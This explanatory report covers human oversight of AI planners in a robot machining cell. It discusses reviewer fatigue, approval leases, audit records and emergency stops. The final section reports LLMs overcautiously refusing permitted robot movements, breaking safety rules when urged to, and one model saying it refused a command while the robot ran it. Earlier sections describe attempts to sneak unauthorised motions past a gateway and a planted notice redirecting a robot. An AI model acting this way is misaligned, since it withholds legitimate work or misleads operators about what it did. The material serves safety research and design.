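Full review is the safest method if the factory pays for enough reviewers and they stay alert for the whole shift. With one overloaded reviewer, it catches about as many flaws as reviewing only the 40 referrals but takes eight times as long. Full review finds more than the 3 flaws found among the referrals only if the reviewer catches more than 3/8 (37.5%) of all flaws.

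The table also shows that improving the selection rule could stop more flawed plans than improving the reviewer's hit rate. If the reviewer caught every flaw among the 40 referrals, one more flawed plan would be stopped each shift. If the selection rule put all 8 flawed plans among the 40, a reviewer with a hit rate of 75% would stop three more.

False alarms increase with the number of plans too. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, reviewers who read all 400 plans would reject about 20 of the 392 sound ones, and only 6 of their 26 rejections would be justified. Reviewers who read only the referred plans would reject about 2 of the 36 sound ones and 3 flawed ones. Reviewers whose rejections usually turn out to be wrong may well start to approve more plans.

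*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with every referral, and finds that the safest number of referrals can be lower than the maximum. The result comes from a model applied to scored data, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how quickly real reviewers tire.

### Remedies, and how much evidence they have

Most of the advice to factories is plausible, but researchers have measured little of it on people who review AI-made plans.

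| Remedy | Measured evidence | What remains advice |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | They can reveal a low hit rate, as in Anthropic's experiment | That they keep reviewers alert |
| Limit on plans per hour | Detection fell after 50 or more requests | Any particular limit |
| Rotation | None in the studies of code review | That it prevents habituation |
| Prediction before seeing the plan | Similar exercises can reduce over-reliance on AI advice | That it works for robot plans |
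| Required checks | General checks often missed silent defects | That specific checks would find them |
| Practice in manual operation | Returning control to operators at intervals reduces complacency | How much practice reviewers need |
| Authority to reject without penalty | None for plan review | That it raises the hit rate |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A factory can partly meet this objection by telling reviewers that some plans are tests the planner didn't write. The cell must block these test plans even if someone approves them.

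With two deliberately flawed plans planted per shift, the illustrative cell would have tested reviewers on 40 plans after 20 shifts. If reviewers caught 30 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The planted errors should include subtle ones, such as the wrong vise. If they were all as obvious as an arm driving into a closed door, the estimate would be far too high.

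The evidence of fatigue justifies a limit on plans per hour, but Anthropic's experiment does not establish the right number, because a permission request may take seconds to review while a plan takes 90 seconds. Forty referrals spread over an eight-hour shift seem manageable, but 40 in the last hour, after a change of order, would not be. The limit therefore has to apply to each hour as well as to the whole shift.

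Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person does too large a share of the reviewing, and suggest a second look at long runs of approvals. Rotation has a drawback in a robot cell, because the operator who remembers fitting soft jaws for an earlier job may be on another machine when the bracket plan arrives. Rotating among people who all work regularly in the cell is safer.

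Asking for a prediction first makes the reviewer think before the planner's answer can influence them. For the bracket, the screen would show the drawing and photographs of both vises and ask which vise to use. An operator who knows about ground faces picks vise 2, and the software then points out that the plan uses vise 1, which exposes a flaw the operator might otherwise have missed. Researchers call such exercises cognitive forcing functions. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by He and colleagues, found that these exercises can reduce over-reliance on AI. At ten seconds each, predictions for 40 plans would take less than seven minutes a shift. They won't help an operator who doesn't know what hard jaws do to a ground face.

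Required checks can become a formality. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box labelled "I have reviewed the plan" invites the same behaviour. A question such as "Which surfaces will the jaws touch?" is better because the operator has to look at the drawing to answer it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. For example, if a factory adds a new question after every missed flaw, operators will eventually stop reading the list.

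Practice has better support. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittently returning control to the operator as a well-established way to prevent complacency. In the illustrative cell, the operator could write the plan for one or two jobs a shift and compare it with the planner's. This maintains the knowledge needed to judge a plan. Moving the arm with the teach pendant trains a different skill, which matters more for recovering from a stop.

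A reviewer's authority to reject plans depends partly on pay and targets. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* advises against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the output is approved. An operator who earns a bonus for parts per shift has this conflict, because every rejection reduces the count. The factory can exclude time lost to rejected plans from the target. It shouldn't penalise honest false alarms, but it should count them, since they show whether the reviewer needs better information.

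### Whether required oversight shifts the blame

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to making human oversight a legal safeguard at all. Such policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green argues that the evidence is against this. The requirement then creates a false sense of security and lets the organisations that build and adopt a faulty system pass responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch its errors. Green adds in an article by Hindi (2025, *Green*) that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

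Green wrote about public agencies, but the argument also fits a robot cell well. Suppose a manager makes one operator approve all 400 plans, and a customer receives brackets with marked faces. The log records the operator's name beside the approval, but not that the operator had 72 seconds to review the plan, that the screen had no information about the jaws, or that the manager had chosen this arrangement. An investigation could easily attribute the defect to operator error.

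*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies that human operators have caught errors by automated systems in relevant cases. It argues that since laws keep requiring effective oversight, somebody has to work out what makes it effective. Drawing on that line of work, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out four conditions an overseer must meet: causal power, epistemic access (the information to judge the system), self-control and fitting intentions.

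The overloaded operator fails at least two of the four conditions. The screen doesn't show the fact that matters, and eight hours of continuous approvals would wear down anyone's self-control. A production bonus would also weaken the operator's intentions. Only the causal power is intact, because the operator can still press "reject". Applied this way, the conditions support Green's complaint about nominal oversight but leave room for better oversight.

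The law does little to close the gap. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the testers who missed 86% of the dangerous commands knew that someone was evaluating them and still weren't careful enough.

Green would instead require the institution to show that its oversight works before relying on it. A factory can do this more easily than most public agencies because it can plant errors in plans, count the plans each person reads in an hour, and measure the finished parts. If these records show that reviewers miss half the flawed plans and the factory changes nothing, its managers are mainly responsible for the next marked bracket. It is fairer to blame an operator who saw the drawing and the jaws before approving the plan, had enough time to review it, and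 faced no penalty for rejecting it.

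## Making sure the approved plan is the one that runs

Suppose the operator has caught the mistake in the bracket plan, moved the job to vise 2 and approved the new version. Arm A may be busy with another blank, so several minutes can pass before the plan starts, and it then takes another minute or so to run. In that time, what the robot does can stop matching what the operator approved:

- The plan can change. Machine 2 is running late, so the AI planner moves the bracket to machine 1, which puts the ground faces back between hard steel jaws.
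- The scene can change. Someone fits hard jaws to vise 2 for another job, or knocks the tray so that blank 14 slides a few millimetres.
- Someone can withdraw permission. The quality department puts the batch of steel on hold after a failed test.
- Software can send another permitted movement instead. A mix-up attaches the bracket's approval to the movement that loads a plain steel plate into vise 1. The arm is allowed to make that movement, so a check of its general permissions would find nothing wrong.

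Some newer planners routinely change plans that are already running. The planner in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) keeps planning while the robot moves, and its latest plan replaces the steps that haven't started. The system in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) calls its planner again when the robot discovers something new, a check fails or a step goes wrong. This lets a robot recover without waiting for a person, but after a few revisions, approval of the original plan may cover none of the remaining steps.

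Companies control hazardous maintenance work with permits that authorise certain people to do specific work within a set time, according to *Permits to work* (2025), a page from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE. Approval of a robot plan can work much the same way, except that software checks the approval.

### Binding the approval to one movement

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, designed such a permit, which they call a lease, for an excavator that takes instructions from a language model. They tested it only in simulation, and an excavator differs from a factory robot. But both carry heavy loads along planned paths, and the same steps would work in the illustrative cell.

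The software first computes a fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anything in the plan changes. It computes a second fingerprint of the generated motion, because an instruction such as "place the blank in vise 2" can produce many paths and the operator saw only one of them in the playback. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write software, approving one version of a plan likewise doesn't authorise the next, even if the request behind it looks the same.

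The lease also includes the state for which the operator approved the plan. For the excavator, this was the position of its joints and base. A robot cell's lease needs more detail, such as which blank is in each tray position, whether vise 2 is empty and which jaws are fitted to it. Checking this state, like the earlier plan checks, depends on someone recording a change of jaws.

Each lease has an expiry time and is valid for one use. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to software agents that change databases. Its system marks an approval as used before the action begins, so the approval can't be reused after a crash partway through. In the cell, the network might fail just after arm A receives its movement, leaving the software without confirmation that the blank reached the vise. If the software tried again, the arm could push a second blank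 into a full vise. With a one-use approval, the cell has to check the vise and obtain a new approval first.

When the excavator is ready to move, a program called the gateway rechecks everything. It does the following before it releases the movement:

1. It confirms that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused.
2. It compares the fingerprints of the action, motion, recorded state and current rules with those in the lease.
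3. It checks that the operator's permission still applies.
4. It measures the joints and confirms that they are close enough to the start of the approved motion.
5. It marks the lease as used and sends the motion.

Nobody can change the rules or permissions while the gateway goes through these steps. A withdrawal therefore takes effect either before the check, which then fails, or after the movement has started. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, also rechecks an action after a person approves it, so the approval can't override a failed check.

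During the run, the excavator's monitor checks every 10 milliseconds whether permission still applies and whether the joints are following the approved motion. If either check fails, the monitor requests a stop, and the machine needs a new lease before it can resume.

A robot cell should also check the result of each step. The system in *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) does this by comparing images taken before and after the step. If the result is uncertain, it looks again. If the step has failed, it may repeat the step, revise it or regenerate the rest of the plan. A factory could reasonably let an approval cover one repeat of an unchanged step, but a regenerated plan needs a new approval.

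An approved action can also have unexpected side effects. Zhang and colleagues' system compares every change an action makes with the changes the application approved, and stops later work if it finds an extra change or can't determine what changed. In a test on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct run and kept every incorrect change from becoming permanent. The equivalent in the cell is to confirm that blank 14 is in vise 2 before machine 2 makes the irreversible cut.

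### What the excavator simulation found

The first test sent 672 requests to the gateway without moving the simulated excavator. Of these, 120 were legitimate, and 552 tried in various ways to get an unauthorised movement accepted. Heydari Shahna and colleagues compared several levels of checking:

| Method | Unauthorised movements let through, of 552 cases |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Physical checks only | 504 |
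| Physical checks and mission limits | 240 |
| All checks at approval, but only the approval token at dispatch | 120 |
| All checks repeated at dispatch, with an exactly unchanged state | 0 |
| Full method, with a tolerance for small changes | 0 |

The other 48 cases could not produce an unauthorised movement under any method. Physical checks made no difference because emptying the bucket in the wrong place is mechanically an ordinary movement. In all 120 cases that passed the token check, the permission, the rules, the target or the state of the machine had changed after approval. The token was still genuine, unexpired and unused, but it no longer matched the situation.

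The full method accepted all 120 legitimate requests. The version that required an exactly unchanged state rejected 24 of them because the tool had drifted by 4 mm, which was within the 10 mm tolerance.

The zeros are less conclusive than 552 cases might suggest, because the researchers wrote both the gateway and the tests. The tests were 24 variations on each of 23 kinds of attempt, so a kind they hadn't thought of could still succeed. Automated searches that adapted to the gateway's responses also failed in 5,120 tries. The method assumes that the operator, the sensors and the software that generates the motion are trustworthy, and that commands can reach the machine only through the gateway. The gateway adds little delay, typically half a millisecond per case.

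The next tests simulated a 30-tonne excavator with soil in its bucket. When the operator closed the dump site half a second after approval, the token-only method still dumped the whole load there. The full method held the load until the site reopened, then dumped it with a new approval.

The researchers also closed the site at ten different moments after the movement had started, in each of four digging conditions. If the system made no further checks, up to 1.23 m³ of soil landed in the closed site. With monitoring, none did if the closure came before dumping began. For closures during dumping, the amount depended on how the machine stopped. The researchers measured the strain on the machine separately, in runs where the site closed while the excavator was still swinging its load:

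| Response to the closure | Most soil in the closed site, closure during dumping | Peak swing torque, as share of limit | Swing back after stopping | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.23 m³ | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hold the current target position | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Slow down smoothly | 0.51 m³ | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
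| Slow down smoothly and curl the bucket back | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

Heydari Shahna and colleagues chose the last response. Less soil fell when the machine held its current target, but with a loaded bucket this kept the swing drive at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. Stopping a robot arm that is carrying a heavy blank involves a similar trade-off, because an abrupt stop could strain the arm or shake the blank loose. Engineers therefore have to choose, for each kind of movement, how the robot should stop when permission is withdrawn.

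The figure of 0.33 m³ is probably optimistic because the simulation paused the excavator while the software computed the stop, typically for 142 milliseconds. A real excavator would have kept moving and pouring soil. Arm A, at its maximum speed of 1 metre per second, would travel 142 mm in that time. Engineers could avoid the delay by computing a stop before each movement begins, as Thumm and colleagues' system does for arms near people.

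### How much may change before an approval lapses

Some change in the machine's state between approval and dispatch is unavoidable. All 52 delayed dispatches in the loaded excavator tests involved some joint drift, so a rule requiring exactly the same state would have blocked every one. But a rule that tolerates too much change would extend the operator's approval to situations they never considered.

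Heydari Shahna and colleagues calculated the tolerance for these tests from how close the approved motion came to the limits of the joints and hydraulic cylinders, then subtracted a reserve for the gaps between the points they checked. This gave about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, which would be too loose for a robot cell. At the end of an arm with a one-metre reach, an error of 0.1 radians in the base joint moves the gripper about 100 mm, enough to miss the blank. The excavator's tolerance is based on whether the machine can follow the motion, but a robot cell's tolerance must also be tight enough for the finished part to be right.

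Suppose someone knocks the tray after the operator approves the bracket plan, and blank 14 slides 3 mm. A camera measures the blank's position to within 1 mm. The direction of the slide determines whether the approved motion can still run.

The plan can run if the camera shows that the blank has moved no more than 4 mm across the gripper's fingers. The fingers have 5 mm of clearance on each side and centre the blank as they close, but the camera's measurement may be off by 1 mm.

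If the blank has moved along the fingers, nothing centres it, and it will sit 3 mm out of place in the vise. The cutting program allows for only 2 mm of spare metal at that end, so the tolerance is 2 − 1 = 1 mm and the gateway should refuse. With a tolerance of 4 mm in both directions, the machine would cut a bracket 1 mm short. The tolerance in each direction therefore has to be based on the later step with the least room for error in that direction.

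If the shifts along the fingers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a tolerance of 1 mm would make the gateway refuse about 127 of the cell's 400 plans in a work shift. A person would need more than three hours to reread them. A tolerance of 2 mm would reduce the refusals to about 18, and 3 mm to about 1, but both would let some badly placed blanks through.

Correcting the motion is better. Schroder and colleagues' software corrects a misplaced grasp using a position from object tracking. *HATS* (2026), a system for controlling several robot arms, stores a plan as a template, updates its positions from sensor data and replans if the scene no longer matches.

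A corrected motion has a new fingerprint, so the approval must specify which corrections are permitted. For the bracket, the operator could approve picking blank 14 anywhere within 10 mm of its original position, provided that the new path passes the automatic checks. The software could mistake one blank for another if a blank moved closer to its neighbour's position than to its own. If the tray positions are 60 mm apart, that would take a move of more than 30 mm, well above the 10 mm limit.

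Only measured quantities should have a tolerance. The blank, alloy, vise and cutting program must match the approval exactly.

### Who may approve, and for how long

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes that an authenticated operator approve ordinary robot missions, and that a supervisor or several independent approvers authorise high-risk ones. The language model can propose actions but never authorise them. In the paper's example, a hospital delivery robot reads a notice saying that its destination is closed and packages should go elsewhere. Even if the notice is true, the robot needs a new approval before it changes the destination. Similarly, if a camera in the illustrative cell picks up a handwritten note saying "use vise 1 today", the planner may show the note to the operator but must not act on it.

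The operator can approve most of the cell's 40 referrals alone. The eight that involve expensive blanks could also require a process engineer's approval, which would add 12 minutes of reading per shift. The engineer should decide before seeing the operator's answer, or the second approval may add little. More people should be able to withdraw permission than to grant it, because a mistaken withdrawal usually only loses production time.

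An approval should last no longer than the job needs. OSHA's *Permitting process* (2015), the US rule on permits for entering confined spaces on construction sites, sets the same limit. If a prohibited condition arises, the supervisor must end the entry. Some temporary conditions only require suspending the permit and reassessing the space, but other conditions require cancelling the permit. Similarly, the bracket's approval could be suspended if a door sticks for a minute, but it should be cancelled if vise 2 gets new jaws.

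The expiry time is mainly meant to limit the effect of changes that software can't detect. Suppose someone makes such a change in the cell twice per eight-hour shift on average, at random times. About 4% of plans that wait ten minutes after approval would then start in a changed cell, compared with 22% of those that wait an hour. Ten minutes would be a sensible limit for one plan. Approval for a class of plans can last much longer, until the class's skills, parts or equipment change or a software update requires reapproval.

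Shift changes need their own rule, because the next operator may not know why the bracket has to go in vise 2. HSE's permit system requires a declaration at handover where necessary. The cell can prompt the incoming operator to confirm any approval that hasn't yet led to a movement. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* warns that permits can pile up at the start of a shift, and suggests spreading the work or adding people who can authorise it. With five referrals an hour and a ten-minute limit, the incoming operator would rarely find more than one or two waiting.

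Issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe", according to the same page. If the operator had approved vise 1, these checks would have made sure the bracket went there.

### What the record must hold

After an accident or a defect, investigators need to establish what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, used these three questions in a mock accident, in which volunteer investigators combined the robot's recorded data with witness interviews. For a robot cell, the record should contain:

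| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The request, the approved plan and both fingerprints | What the person approved |
| The drawings, photographs and check results on the screen | What the person could have known |
| The approver's name and role, the time spent, and the number of plans waiting | Whether the review was realistic |
| The state of the cell at approval and at dispatch | What changed in between |
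| Every revision, withdrawal and refused dispatch | How the plan reached its final form |
| Time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands and planner decisions | Whether the robot followed the plan |
| Versions of the planner, skills and rules | Whether the same fault could recur |

Suppose a customer returns a bracket with marked faces three weeks later. If photographs from both approval and dispatch show hard jaws in vise 2, the operator missed them. If the jaws were soft at approval and hard at dispatch, someone changed them and the recheck did not detect the change. If they were soft both times, the investigator should look at the clamping force and at where arm A actually went. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a paper on robot planning in manufacturing, similarly argues that operators must be able to trace a failed assembly to a blocked camera view, a drift in position or a wrong precondition, and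 treats a model's free-text account as too imprecise for this.

The approval record has to include the evidence the reviewer saw. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that logs of AI workflows may not preserve it. The paper's design stores each decision with its evidence and checks that record against the current item and rules before an irreversible action. They tested the design by replaying records of past decisions, so it is still unclear how well it works in live use.

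Storing the sensor data is a problem. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which overwrites its oldest data. Aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours, and some car recorders hold as little as 30 seconds. This works for a collision, which people notice at once, but the data on the returned bracket would have been overwritten long before the customer sent it back. A factory should keep the much smaller approval record for as long as customers might return parts, and save the sensor data whenever a check fails or someone stops the robot.

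The law requires only part of this record. Besides the one-year and five-year logs, the EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in their software and of changes to the software or its configuration. None of these provisions clearly covers the approval of an ordinary task plan. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, had reached its final draft in June 2026 but wasn't finished.

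The factory also has to decide who can see the record. In the forklift accident that Ståhl and Romani imagine, neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out what failed. If a bracket comes out marked, the operator who approved the plan should be able to see the photographs taken at approval and at dispatch, since they may show that someone changed the jaws after the review.

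## Stopping or taking over a robot while it runs

Suppose someone fits hard jaws to vise 2 after the operator has approved the bracket plan, and the recheck misses the change. The operator notices it as arm A carries blank 14 towards machine 2. Nobody is in danger, but the vise will mark the part. An emergency stop would prevent that, but it could leave the arm in the machine's doorway with a heavy blank in its gripper. Pausing the arm before it enters the machine would protect the part without blocking the door.

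### Ways to intervene

| Intervention | What it does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button, and all hazardous machine functions cease | Someone may be about to get hurt |
| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a gate switch, stops the hazards it guards against | Someone enters the cell, whether or not anyone notices |
| Normal stop | The cell shuts down without releasing its load | The shift ends |
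| Pause | The arm holds its position or waits at the end of a step | Something needs checking |
| Speed reduction | The arm continues more slowly | A person is near, or a plan is running for the first time |
| Enabling switch | The arm can move only while a person holds the switch in its middle position | An engineer works inside the fence |
| Manual control | A person moves the arm with the teach pendant | The arm has jammed |
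| Editing the remaining plan | The planner or a person changes steps that haven't started | The plan uses the wrong vise |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added the normal stop partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The same article lists performance level d as the default reliability grade for protective stops, enabling switches and reduced speed, and level c, one grade lower, for the emergency stop. The lower grade fits the emergency stop's legal role as a backup to other safeguards. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

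Engineers also classify stops by what happens to motion and power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes three categories:

- **Category 0:** The controller cuts power to the robot immediately, and each joint brakes as fast as it can. The arm may leave its programmed path.
- **Category 1:** The arm brakes under control and stays on its path. The controller cuts the power once the arm stands still.
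- **Category 2:** The arm brakes under control and the power stays on, while the safety system monitors that the arm doesn't move.

An emergency stop must end with the power off, so it has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the power on, which suits short interruptions because the robot can resume sooner and its electrical contacts wear less. An ordinary pause button may also leave the power on, but it lacks the safety-rated monitoring, so pressing it does not make it safe to reach near the gripper.

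If arm A were halfway through the door of machine 2, a category 0 stop could swing it into the frame. A category 1 stop would keep it on the approved path but might take longer. Stopping distance also depends on speed, load and arm extension, and Epson, a robot maker, gives figures for different combinations of these in *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*. An AI planner that picks a heavier blank or a longer reach changes how far the arm travels after a stop, so engineers should base their limits on the worst combination it can choose.

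### Why a watching person can't be the main protection

A person who sees a dangerous movement needs time to recognise it, decide and press a button. The arm's travel follows the same formula as for the Simplex monitor, with the person's reaction time t instead of the monitor's delays:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of one second, arm A at its maximum speed travels 1 metre before the braking starts and 0.2 metres during the 0.4 seconds of braking, or 1.2 metres in all. At 0.25 metres per second with the same braking force, it travels 0.25 metres before the braking starts and 0.0125 metres during it, or about 0.26 metres in all. The brakes' 0.1-second delay would add 10 centimetres at the higher speed and 2.5 centimetres at the lower.

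The lower speed is the usual limit for manual work. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual for inspectors, explains that this speed should be slow enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact. The experiments behind such limits were small and don't clearly support this specific speed.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, had nine men watch a robot arm move back and forth to the same target 20 to 30 times. On three randomly chosen movements, the arm overshot the target and the men had to hit a palm button. When the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second, they took about 0.40 seconds to respond and it overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, they took about 0.25 seconds because the faster error was easier to see, but the arm overran by 10.9 centimetres.

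These men had practised and were watching for this error. Helander and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, in which people pressed a pendant button to raise the robot's arm and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to react. Adding two standard deviations, to cover nearly everyone, gives 1.42 seconds. At 14 centimetres per second, the arm would travel about 20 centimetres in that time, which is about as close as someone programming a robot would hold their face to it. At 25 centimetres per second, it would travel 35.5 centimetres and could hit them. Helander and colleagues called the 25-centimetre-per-second limit "clearly arbitrary", but it is still the maximum in the 2025 standard.

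*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested five students and four industrial workers and found that the arm travelled further before they stopped it when they had a demanding task, when the light was poor, or when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a robot speed of 17 centimetres per second for work near robots without dead-man (enabling) switches. These switches stop the arm if the person either lets go or squeezes harder, and a startled person is likely to do one of the two without having to find a button.

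A fast-moving robot can also make people flinch, perhaps into another machine. The *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) slows the arm enough to keep the probability of such a movement below a set level. It is based on a study of 29 people's involuntary movements near a robot, and its validation test had only 11 participants.

Helander's participants saw the same movement repeatedly, so an overshoot stood out. AI-made plans remove that advantage because the movements vary. An operator beside the illustrative cell sees 400 plans a shift, and arm A may have a good reason to approach a different machine from a different side. The operator can mistake a wrong movement for a new one until the arm is nearly touching something. A worker may also hesitate to press the button when stopping the line carries a penalty, a problem that Helander and colleagues include in their model.

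### How far away a safeguard has to be

A light curtain doesn't have to judge whether a movement is wrong, but the integrator has to put it far enough away that the arm stops before the person gets there. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the current edition, which ISO (2024) published in November of that year:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres, and K is the person's approach speed. T is the total response time, made up of the safety system's reaction time, the machine's stopping time, and a tolerance. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach before the device responds. Z covers application-specific uncertainty, such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with age.

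Suppose the operator refills the tray through an opening with a light curtain. The curtain and safety controller need 0.05 seconds, arm A needs 0.5 seconds including the brake delay, and the tolerance is 0.05 seconds, so T is 0.6 seconds. Let D_DS be 100 millimetres and Z be 40. The standard's speed for a reaching hand is 2,000 millimetres per second, which gives:

S = 2,000 × 0.6 + 100 + 40 = 1,340 mm

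Because this distance is more than 500 millimetres, the integrator may use the walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second instead, which reduces S to 1,100 millimetres. The integrator measures S from the nearest point the arm can reach, including any distance the arm travels while stopping.

If a colleague had to notice the intrusion and press a button, which added one second, S would rise to 2,700 millimetres. Even that distance would not protect anyone while the colleague was looking at a review screen.

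### Safe exits for each step

Stopping a robot can create hazards. A vacuum gripper that loses power can drop the part it is holding. Interrupting a weld may leave a weak point that nobody can see later. If the arm has pinned someone against a machine, cutting the power applies the brakes and can keep the person trapped, so workers need to know how to release them. Releasing the brakes can also let an unsupported arm drop. ISO 10218-1 has a separate heading for movement without drive power in both its design chapter and its instruction chapter.

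In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams should define an approved exit for robots that lose their authorisation partway through an action. Some exits may already exist. PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, includes separate states for holding, stopping and aborting, and the batch-control standard ISA-88 has similar ones. Valves and grippers may also have a set position for when power fails. Engineers still have to check that these exits cover every step of a plan.

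For the bracket plan, now using vise 2, the exits could look like this:

| Step | Exit if the operator withdraws approval |
|---|---|
| 1. Pick blank 14 | Back away, or return the blank to its place if the gripper has closed |
| 2. Wait for door 2 and arm B | Stay outside with the blank, and put it back if the wait is long |
| 3. Place the blank in vise 2 | Back out along the path just travelled, while the PLC keeps the door open |
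| 4. Close vise 2 | Reopen the vise with the arm still holding the blank, then back out |
| 5. Let go and withdraw | Finish withdrawing and leave the blank clamped |
| 6. Close door 2 | Finish closing, but don't start cutting |
| 7. Run cutting program 208 | Lift the cutter clear, stop the spindle and keep the part for inspection |

Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, and the table covers only the first. If someone opens the gate while arm A is backing out, the protective stop must halt the arm at once, even in the doorway, because preventing an injury matters more than saving the blank.

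Each exit is also a movement that someone has to approve. Engineers should prepare and test it as a skill, because if an AI planner had to invent an exit with the arm already inside the machine, there would be no time to check or review it. The approved plan can then include the exit for every step. Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing exits by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's movement with the approved exit. The cell should also record how quickly the withdrawal of authorisation reaches the motors. Engineers need to test exits under load too, as the excavator simulation showed.

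### Whether a stop request may pass through the AI planner

Telling a robot to stop in ordinary language is convenient, and a language model that runs the robot's skills could act on the command. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested how well such models keep to safety rules over a long session with a humanoid robot.

The model received five rules once, at the start. It had to stop if the camera disconnected, keep to 30% speed when a person was within 1 metre, and not move at all when a person was within 0.5 metres. It also had to sit down when the battery fell below 15% and stay inside the workspace. A script then gave it 100 commands, some urging it to ignore a rule, while the simulated person came closer, the camera failed and the battery ran down. Each of four models completed five sessions with the full conversation history and five with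 only recent messages and a summary, 40 sessions in all. Most results come from text with invented sensor readings, though a physics simulation gave a similar ranking.

| Model | Violations in 500 commands, full history | Violations in 500 commands, short history | Other problems per session, full history | Other problems per session, short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 40.6 | 22.8 |
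| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 78.6 | 45.8 |
| qwen3:8b, run locally | 156 | 51 | Near 100 | Near 100 |

The "other problems" were refusing a slow movement that the rules allowed, refusing without consulting any sensor, and skipping a required sensor check.

Excessive caution was much more common than violations in the first three models. When a person was between 0.5 and 1 metre away, the correct response to a command for 60% speed was to move at 30%. This situation came up 17 times in each session. With the full history, Gemini responded correctly an average of 1.8 times per session and refused the other commands. Claude never responded correctly in three sessions, but did so 13 to 15 times in each of the other two. A larger qwen model had no violations in the physics simulation, but it refused 62% of commands outright. Some of those refusals were correct,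 because the script was designed to trigger the rules, but an operator who faces that many refusals will look for a way around the system.

Behaviour also changed as the sessions went on. After the battery ran low, Claude and Gemini checked only the battery, for up to 15 and 12 commands in a row. This did no harm because they were right to refuse movement then, but checking only the battery would be dangerous under other conditions. In four of its five full-history sessions, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands because the camera was "disconnected", for up to eight commands after it had reconnected. Shortening the history stopped this, but it also removed the early turns in which the model had begun routinely checking every sensor, and GPT-4o-mini's violations nearly doubled.

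In one case, with a person 0.6 metres away, GPT-4o-mini generated a reply rejecting a command for 50% speed, but the robot carried out the command at that speed. An operator who relied on the reply would have thought the robot was standing still. In an early run, Gemini received a command urging it to continue while the camera was disconnected and a person was nearby. It called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its turn, which left the robot unresponsive. The researchers then capped each command at 20 function calls, but Gemini still hit the cap 21 times.

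The third result is the delay, with median response times of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds for the cloud models and 1.3 to 1.8 seconds for the small local model. Arm A would travel 3.7 metres in the shortest cloud median, more than three times as far as it travels when a person presses a button after one second.

All four models in the table are small and date from 2024 or 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 should break fewer rules. But even a model with better judgement might not stop the arm when the operator needs it to, because the network could fail or the model could still be processing another request. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed monitors should enforce time-critical rules and that an independent watchdog should limit the model's function calls. They think language models could help enforce rules that are hard to program, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first, but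 they haven't tested such rules yet.

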